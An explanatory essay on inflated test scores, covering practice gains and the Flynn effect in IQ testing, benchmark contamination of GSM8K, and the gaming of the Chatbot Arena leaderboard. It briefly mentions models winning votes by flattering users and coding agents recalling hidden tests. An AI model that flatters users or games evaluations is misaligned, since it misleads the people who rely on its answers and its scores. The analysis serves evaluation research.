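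A higher score on a second attempt isn't necessarily inflated. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* sets out three possible causes, following a 2007 classification by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad. The ability itself may have grown. Irrelevant influences, such as nerves, may have affected the score less the second time, in which case the second score is the better measure. Or the candidate may have learned skills and strategies that help only on that test.

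To find out which cause matters most, researchers have looked at where the gains occur. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, pooled studies of people who had taken IQ tests twice and found that the gains were smallest on the subtests that load most on g. They used psychologist Arthur Jensen's method of correlated vectors, which calculates the correlation between the subtests' g loadings and the gains on those subtests.

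The table applies the method to the three subtests above. All gains are in standard deviations.

| Subtest | g loading | Gain if g rises by 0.5 | Gain from test-specific skills | Gain from both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pattern completion | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Symbol copying | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with g loading | | +1 | −1 | −1 |

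If practice raised only g, each subtest would improve in proportion to its g loading. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues found the opposite pattern, as would be expected if people had mostly learned tricks for particular subtests. Such tricks would transfer poorly to other tasks.

The last column shows a weakness in this conclusion. In that column, g has risen by half a standard deviation, which is a large improvement, but the correlation is still −1 because symbol copying gained even more from test-specific skills. A negative correlation is therefore good evidence that something other than g rose, but it can't show that g stayed the same.

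Psychometricians have long made related objections, mostly about using the method to compare ethnic groups. Wicherts (2017), in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, reviews work by Dolan and colleagues, who showed that the method can produce a high positive correlation when g is not the main source of a difference, and by Ashton and Lee, who showed that it can produce a low one when g is the source. When Wicherts applied the method to single questions, it still appeared to show a difference in g after he replaced one group's answers to a reasoning test with answers to questionnaires about anger, anxiety and personality. That absurd result doesn't carry over directly to the 2007 study, which compared whole subtests. But Wicherts notes that nobody had formally studied the version te Nijenhuis and colleagues used, which pools many studies.

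Weak transfer is still the most plausible interpretation, because an hour of puzzles is very unlikely to make people much more intelligent. Some other evidence for it doesn't depend on the disputed method. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of AI benchmarks, cites research in which practice and coaching raised scores on parts of an IQ test but made the test a worse predictor of performance on other tasks. Psychologists therefore advise against giving the same person a test too often. Fodor expects the problem to be worse for language models, because developers can adapt a model to a task far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a person.

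### Rising scores across generations

IQ scores have also risen in whole populations, where most people never practised for the tests. Test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, which hides the rise, but it appears when people take an old edition or when researchers compare generations on the same questions. Psychologists call it the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) puts it at about three points per decade in the United States, steady for about a century, and at seven or eight points per decade in some other countries.

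At three points per decade, scores rise 30 points in a century, so the average American of a hundred years ago would score 70 by today's norms, and half the population would score lower. A score of 70 is a common cut-off in diagnosing intellectual disability. It is implausible that half the population was intellectually disabled, so at least part of the rise must reflect something narrower than general intelligence.

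Historically, scores have risen most on tests of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without much learned knowledge. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) analyzed the scores of 1,187 American children who took one of three editions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose more on the performance subtests, which involve tasks such as puzzles and patterns, than on the verbal ones when the researchers compared editions, but verbal gains were slightly larger when they compared birth cohorts. They found no clear pattern across individual subtests. The gains also didn't closely follow g loadings, as performance subtests rose more than their loadings would predict and verbal subtests rose less.

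Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, applied the method of correlated vectors to 11 sets of results covering 16,663 people. The correlation between g loadings and generational gains was −0.38, so scores tended to rise somewhat less on subtests with higher g loadings. This result has the same weakness as the finding about practice, and g could still have risen along with narrower skills.

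A more direct approach is to ask whether a given score means the same thing in both generations. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. In the general definition that Wicherts uses, a test has it when

P(X | θ, v) = P(X | θ).

Here X is the score, θ is the ability the test is meant to measure, and v is the group a person belongs to. The equation means that people with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that people at a certain level of reasoning ability had a 50 per cent chance of solving a pattern puzzle in 1967, but a 70 per cent chance in 1999, because such puzzles had become common in magazines. The later generation would score higher without reasoning any better, and the test would not be invariant.

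Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this in five data sets. Three were their own, from Dutch tests, and the longest ran from 1967 to 1999. They fitted a statistical model in which a few underlying abilities account for the scores on all the subtests, and required the link between abilities and scores to be the same in both generations. If an ability rises by half a standard deviation and a subtest loads 0.8 on it, the subtest score should rise by 0.4 standard deviations. A rise of 0.9 does not fit the model, so something other than the ability must have made the subtest easier.

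The researchers concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". Some subtests had become easier or harder for the later generation by the same amount at every level of ability. Some abilities may still have risen, but the difference between the average scores of 1967 and 1999 can't be treated as a gain in intelligence.

The misfit also appears in individual questions. Fox and Mitchum proposed in 2013 that people born later approach abstract problems differently, and *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (2014) used their idea to predict which questions in a series-completion test would show the largest gains. The predictions held up fairly well, and this test was not invariant either. If the gains are concentrated in certain kinds of question, they look more like a widespread new skill than a rise in everything the test is meant to measure.

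*It Runs in the Family* notes that the rise has recently slowed or reversed in some parts of the world. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that fluid reasoning declined among German students between 2012 and 2022. Because the test passed the check for invariance, this decline is easier to interpret as a change in ability than many of the earlier rises.

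### Does schooling raise intelligence?

More schooling is one likely cause of the Flynn effect, and there is good evidence that it raises IQ scores. But children with high scores also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets, with more than 600,000 people, from studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency.

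| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | Gain per extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Comparing people who had similar scores before their schooling diverged | 1.2 |
| Using laws that made everyone stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

Changes in compulsory schooling laws probably give the most trustworthy estimate of how much schooling raises IQ scores, because pupils did not choose the extra schooling. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory school in the 1960s, at different times in different municipalities, and each extra year raised young men's scores at the military draft by about 3.7 points. The gains from such laws showed no sign of fading with age.

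The smallest figure may still be too high. Childhood test scores contain error, so of two children with the same score, the one who later goes to university was probably already slightly more able. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) found that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks after adjusting for this error. The largest figure comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed such children into adulthood.

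Part of that largest figure also comes from tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points per year on those tests, but it was still 3.8 on others, including tests of reasoning and processing speed, so some of the benefit extended beyond what teachers had taught. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that lessons may strengthen memory and reasoning by making pupils use them, but that pupils may also pick up strategies for taking tests.

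Psychologists disagree about whether any of this raises g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different cognitive tests at 70. If education worked through g, people with more education should have done better on all ten tests, roughly in proportion to each test's g loading. A model in which education acted directly on particular skills fitted the data better. However, the study covered only one group of people, and its early test was also imperfect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the matter three years later, because nearly all of their studies reported scores on specific tests and did not estimate g.

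How much the answer matters depends on how the score is used. Better reading and arithmetic are worth having even if g stays the same, so these gains are more than score inflation. But an employer who uses an IQ score to predict how well someone will learn an unfamiliar job relies on g, and may expect too much of a person whose score rose because schooling improved particular skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points gained from education themselves improve people's work or health.

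The same score can therefore mean different things in groups that reached it in different ways. Imagine three people who each score 106. The first is new to the test, and we should expect this person to score about four points above average on a new task that correlates at 0.67 with it. The second scored 100 on the identical test last month. If the six-point gain is entirely specific to that test, we should expect an average score on the new task. The third would have scored 100 without several extra years of school, and will probably do better than average if the new task involves reading or arithmetic. For other tasks, there is too little evidence so far to say.

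## GSM8K: rewriting a maths test to check its scores

GSM8K is a benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, published by OpenAI in 2021. It has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. In one test problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. The problems need only the four basic operations, and nearly every answer is a positive whole number. A program usually marks a model's response by comparing the last number in it with the answer key.

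By June 2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent on GSM8K. But the questions and answers had been on the internet for three years, and language models learn from web text, so some models had probably been trained on them. Koretz and colleagues had checked a school district's scores by bringing back a test that its teachers no longer prepared pupils for. With language models, an old test may be in the training data too, so researchers have to write a new one.

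### Building a matching test

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues remade the test for ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs identify the object in a photograph. They collected new photographs by following the original procedure and retested existing programs on them. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of the programs largely held, so ImageNet had still been a good guide to which program was better. The programs may have adapted to the old photographs, or the new ones may have been harder. Recht and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely.

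Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) modelled their study of GSM8K, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, on this work and took great care to match the test's difficulty. Their company, Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on a new test called GSM1k. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one that took a specified number of steps, without help from chatbots. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the two tests match, leaving 1,205.

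They then showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent they would get by guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new test is probably no harder. The researchers also ran two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K and found little difference between the tests. This check is less convincing because one of the two models was GPT-2, whose largest version solved less than 1 per cent of either test.

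### Which models lost marks

The table shows the percentage of problems that six of the roughly 60 models solved.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

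A small gap for a single model is weak evidence. For a model that solves half the problems, the gap has a standard error of about two points, so a gap of three could easily be due to chance. The gap also depends on the prompt, which included five solved examples before each question. When the researchers changed the examples and the answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeekMath 7B RL's score on GSM8K rose from 18.7 per cent to 76.0, and its gap went from −3.1 to 6.4. Patterns across whole families of models are better evidence. Nearly every Phi model from Microsoft and nearly every model from the French company Mistral did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k.

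The strongest models of the time had little or no gap. Their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model.

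Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *L* of the test. If the memorised problems are as hard as the rest, its score is *L* + (1 − *L*)*a*, which exceeds *a* by *L*(1 − *a*). With a tenth of the test memorised, a model that can solve half the problems gains five percentage points, but one that can solve 95 per cent gains only half a point. So a strong model could have memorised a good part of GSM8K and still score almost the same on a rewritten test of equal difficulty.

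A model with a large gap between its two scores may still be able to reason. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated, but most of it reflected an ability to solve problems it had never seen.

A model can get a high score without any such ability. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained tiny models on the test questions of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K. Three versions of a model called BART, the smallest with 23 million parameters, then scored between 98 and 99.4 per cent on GSM8K, when the best score on a public leaderboard was 95.6. All three scored zero, which is worse than guessing, on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science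 quiz that the training did not include. This was a worst case, very different from a model coming across a few test questions on the web.

### Memorised answers or similar practice

To find out whether leaked questions caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the GSM8K test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text that it has seen in training. For each test item, the researchers calculated

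(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th piece of the text, p is the probability that the model gave it after reading the pieces before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c makes the results comparable between models that split text into pieces of different lengths. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a result closer to zero means that the model found the text more predictable.

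Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. The strength of this relationship is not entirely clear, because the paper's abstract gives r² = 0.36 for the rank correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6, but the analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits the lower figure better, since a correlation of 0.6 across dozens of models would produce a much smaller p-value.

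The models that found the test most predictable did not always have the largest gaps. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had the second-largest gap, but the test was not especially predictable to it. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though the test was very predictable to them and their developers had reported a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by collecting training problems that resemble GSM8K or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it.

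Researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR draw the same distinction in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). They use "benchleaking" for cases where a benchmark's own test examples enter the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for optimization that doesn't use those examples. Either can make a model score lower on a fresh test than on the original, so a gap between the scores doesn't show which occurred.

Proving a leak therefore takes other evidence. A developer can search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in the benchmark, but outsiders rarely have that data. They can measure how predictable the questions are to a model, as Zhang and colleagues did, but a question may be predictable just because its wording is ordinary. They can also give a model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the second half. This test is more specific, but the first half may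 make much of the second easy to guess.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

Writing 1,205 problems by hand takes a lot of work. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, refreshed the test with less work by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. These versions cover a much narrower range than newly written problems, but they require the same reasoning as the originals, so a model that understands an original should be able to solve them. The researchers also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant detail.

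The table gives the percentage that four of their 25 models solved.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. Lower scores on problems with extra conditions are weak evidence for this, because the conditions make a problem longer and pupils would do worse too. The extra conditions also barely affected o1-preview's scores.

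Desi Ivanova and two co-authors argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, that many of the drops in the second column were not statistically significant. Each original score is based on only 100 questions, so a score of 87 has a standard error of more than three points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the scores as exact. They had also emphasised how much a model's score varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. But Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of three points, and luck alone would produce about four for a model with a 79 per cent chance of solving each of 100 questions.

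Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will solve it whatever names it uses, so chance should hardly affect the score. That is a reasonable description of an ideal reasoner, but the scores of a model that reasons well and makes occasional slips would also vary, so the variation can't show that a model is only matching patterns.

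Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models using a method that allows for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they took this into account, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found was that the models had learned patterns from their training data.

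The original data are consistent with this conclusion about Gemma. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9 per cent of its individual calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. Over a four-step problem, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but Gemma's fell by eight. The other 12 models showed no significant change, but a study based on 100 questions can easily miss a small drop.

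The score drops caused by irrelevant details are harder to explain away, because at 20 to 70 points they are far too large to be luck. Długosz and colleagues did not retest these questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. The researchers first showed some models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail, but this did not help most of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human scores, which would be a useful comparison because schoolchildren often assume that every number in a problem is there for a reason.

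People still often cite these 2024 results, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post about the frontier models of 2026, reports no known earlier follow-up that explicitly showed them to be out of date. But the 2024 scores already suggested that models were improving. The irrelevant details lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and that of o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers, by 19. After two more years of rapid progress, the loss is probably much smaller, and the 2024 figures are poor evidence about current models.

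### Models that write out the test

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provided much more direct evidence of leaks. It reports signs that coding agents recall hidden tests, and it also examines four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. Researchers usually test a base model by giving it several solved examples and a new question, then stopping it once it has answered, but in this study they let the models keep writing after answering.

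ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered the question about Janet's ducks and then wrote out the next problems in the GSM8K test, in order and with worked solutions, although none of them were in its input. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example".

The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For GSM8K, the full question and the final number had to match. They did not count the question they had asked or the solved examples they had supplied. They then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked item as wrong in the model's ordinary test results.

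The table shows the GSM8K results. The last column is the adjusted score divided by the share of questions the model did not reproduce.

| Base model | Share of test reproduced | Ordinary score | Adjusted score | Score on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 84.15 | 83.62 | about 84 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 85.29 | 80.97 | about 85 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 71.72 | 68.84 | about 72 |
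| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 91.21 | 17.21 | about 86 |

ERNIE's fall from 91.21 to 17.21 is mostly a result of the scoring rule. With 80.1 per cent of the test marked wrong in advance, even a perfect model could score only 19.9. The rule gives no credit for problems that a model has memorised but could also have solved, and most GSM8K problems are easy for a model of this strength. ERNIE got about 92 per cent of the reproduced questions right and about 86 per cent of the others, so its true ability is probably much closer to 86 than to 17. On that estimate, the leak added around five points to its score, and without them ERNIE would be roughly level with DeepSeek and Hy3-preview.

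Even 86 may be too high, because ERNIE could have trained on the remaining questions without reproducing them in this experiment. A test with unseen questions would give a better estimate. GSM1k may no longer qualify, because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025.

The leak made more difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE reproduced 34.6 per cent of them. By the same arithmetic, it got about 76 per cent of those right and 50 per cent of the rest. Its ordinary score of 59 put it at least eight points ahead of the other three models, which scored between 48 and 51, but that lead disappears on the questions it did not reproduce. This fits the formula L(1 − a), because memorised answers raise the score more on a test that the model finds hard.

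ERNIE's average score over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four models before adjustment, at 85.17, and the lowest after it, at 68.55. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. ERNIE's drop from first to last is good evidence that its scores are the least trustworthy, but not that it is the weakest model.

The low figures for DeepSeek do not prove that its training data were clean, as the researchers point out. A model may have trained on a test item without being able to recite it, or may recite it only after a different prompt. The strict rule also misses partial matches. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough checks, DeepSeek reproduced 23.2 per cent of the questions, but it reproduced both the question and the benchmark's solution in only 2.4 per cent of cases. If a developer had trained a model on reworded GSM8K problems, or on thousands of imitations, this method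 would probably not detect it.

Occasionally a model reproduces test text without having memorised it. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. All four models reproduced between 12 and 15 per cent of it, probably because a model that has seen one sentence of a pair can easily write the other.

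## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking under competitive pressure

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models labelled A and B, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can favour a model for its reputation. The site uses the votes to rank the models on a leaderboard. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its organisers have called themselves LMSYS, then LMArena, and now Arena.

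This design avoids the main weakness of GSM8K because it has no answer key for a model to memorise, and visitors keep asking new questions, including open-ended ones that a program could not mark. But the votes only record which answers visitors prefer. Many people read the leaderboard as a ranking of how capable the models are, so AI companies have a strong incentive to rank high on it.

### From votes to ratings

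Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. To make the results look like chess ratings, Arena takes the base-10 logarithm of each strength, multiplies it by 400 and adds 1,000, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model rated 1,300 is 10^(100/400) = 1.78 times as strong as one rated 1,200, and should beat it 1.78 / 2.78 = 64 per cent of the time. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4 per cent of the time.

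At first the Arena used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every contest, so the ratings depended on the order of the votes. The organisers replaced it in December 2023, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the new ratings as significantly more stable.

One number per model is still a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million votes and found that contests between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Correcting for this improved the predictions but barely changed the leaderboard order, so the formula seems good enough for ranking as long as the votes are a fair sample.

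### Picking the best of several versions

A company often finishes training with several versions of a model and has to choose one. Suppose it enters N equally good versions in the Arena under code names, waits for the votes, and publishes only the version with the highest rating. Since the versions are equally good, luck in the voting determines which one the company publishes.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that all N of them are below x standard errors is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single error. With ten versions, this chance is one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, or x = 1.5. So the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will be overrated by at least 1.5 standard errors half the time. The average overrating is 1.54 standard errors for ten versions and 2.00 for 27.

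The standard error depends on the number of votes. If two models are evenly matched, the share of wins after 1,000 votes has a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. One rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points.

| Versions tested | Average excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
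|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

This excess is pure luck, and new votes will gradually remove it. But real versions also differ in how much voters like them. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version has 1,000 votes. The highest rating will be about 46 points above the average version. By the formula for regression to the mean, about 11 of those points are luck. The other 35 are a true difference, but only in the sense that voters will keep preferring that version however many of them vote.

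### Private testing before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Its sample of contests from early 2025 showed that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models in the month before it launched Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories none.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere had its own models on the leaderboard. The authors disclose this, and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors' models.

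The researchers could not see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Instead, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily be luck. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company that published only the higher-rated one would have gained four places without improving the model. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is somewhat larger than luck usually produces, so voters probably did prefer one version.

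Singh and colleagues also criticised how the Arena retires models. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the organisers officially listed only 47 as retired. To show how this can distort the ranking, they simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on one kind, but only 20 per cent on the other. If D retires before visitors start asking for the second kind, B avoids those losses and ends up ranked too high. Visitors' questions do change. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. The simulation doesn't show how large the error is in practice, because real models may not differ as sharply as the simulated ones.

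### Training on the Arena's questions

Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the questions they collected from Arena visitors in December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025. A company that has seen last month's questions can therefore prepare for next month's, and companies whose models appear in more contests see more questions. The researchers estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent.

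To find out how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

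| Training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the gain did not transfer to MMLU, and Singh and colleagues concluded that it was highly specific to the Arena. However, MMLU is a poor test of transfer because practice on chat questions is unlikely to teach a model many new facts. A better test would use open-ended questions from people who don't visit the Arena. If the model improved on those too, the Arena's data would have made it a better assistant.

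In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment can't show a gain in the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on an earlier finding that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6 per cent with the Arena's. But *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found only moderate agreement between AI judges and the Arena's voters. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are, was between 0.43 and 0.54, which means the two rankings put roughly three quarters of all pairs of models in the same order. Training on the Arena's questions probably helps a model win votes, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

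### Length, formatting and tone

A model can also win votes through the way it presents its answers. The organisers looked into this because GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of style to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The extended formula is

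log odds that A beats B = βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each β is the logarithm of a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is how much that feature sways voters. For length, z is based on the difference divided by the total, so the same gap counts for more between short answers. A gap of 20 tokens (pieces of text) gives a ratio of 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20. The program estimates every β and γ together. The corrected ranking uses only the β values to estimate which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

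Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially and tied for first place on hard questions.

The correction may remove too much. An answer can be long because it explains each step of the reasoning, and voters may prefer it for the explanation. In that case, discounting length also discounts quality, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The correction also can't remove the effect of anything it doesn't measure.

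The organisers next studied the effect of tone on votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, found that very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and mildly negative ones 78 per cent. Those figures don't account for other differences between the answers. In a regression that also included the model, length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the one for length, and emojis had almost no effect. Very negative answers did better than mildly negative ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

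Besides using a cheerful tone, an agreeable model could please voters by endorsing their mistaken opinions. Chen and colleagues could not detect this because they told the program that classified the answers to ignore what the user had written.

### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the one it released to the public. Meta had customised the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers' statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected. The organisers published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the released version to the Arena.

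The experimental version dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone, so it had won some of its votes through presentation. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed that the problem went beyond the Arena. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

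The Arena score came from a different model than the one people could download, so they could not use it to judge how good the downloadable model was. This was a more basic problem than score inflation.

### What the organisers dispute

LMArena replied to each of the main claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. On private testing, it calculated that publishing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point figure is close to the 14 points in the table above and is a reasonable estimate of the part of the gain due to luck.

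Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. The two results imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, and nothing in the Arena's data supports either figure. The most important fact still in dispute is how much real versions differ. Settling it would require the private scores, which the Arena shares only with the companies concerned.

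LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that it is good to help companies find their best version. The Decoder quotes an earlier statement in which the organisers called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is fair if the leaderboard is meant to measure visitors' preferences, but much less convincing if it is meant to show which model reasons best or makes the fewest mistakes, because a company can gain places by choosing the version with longer and more cheerful answers.

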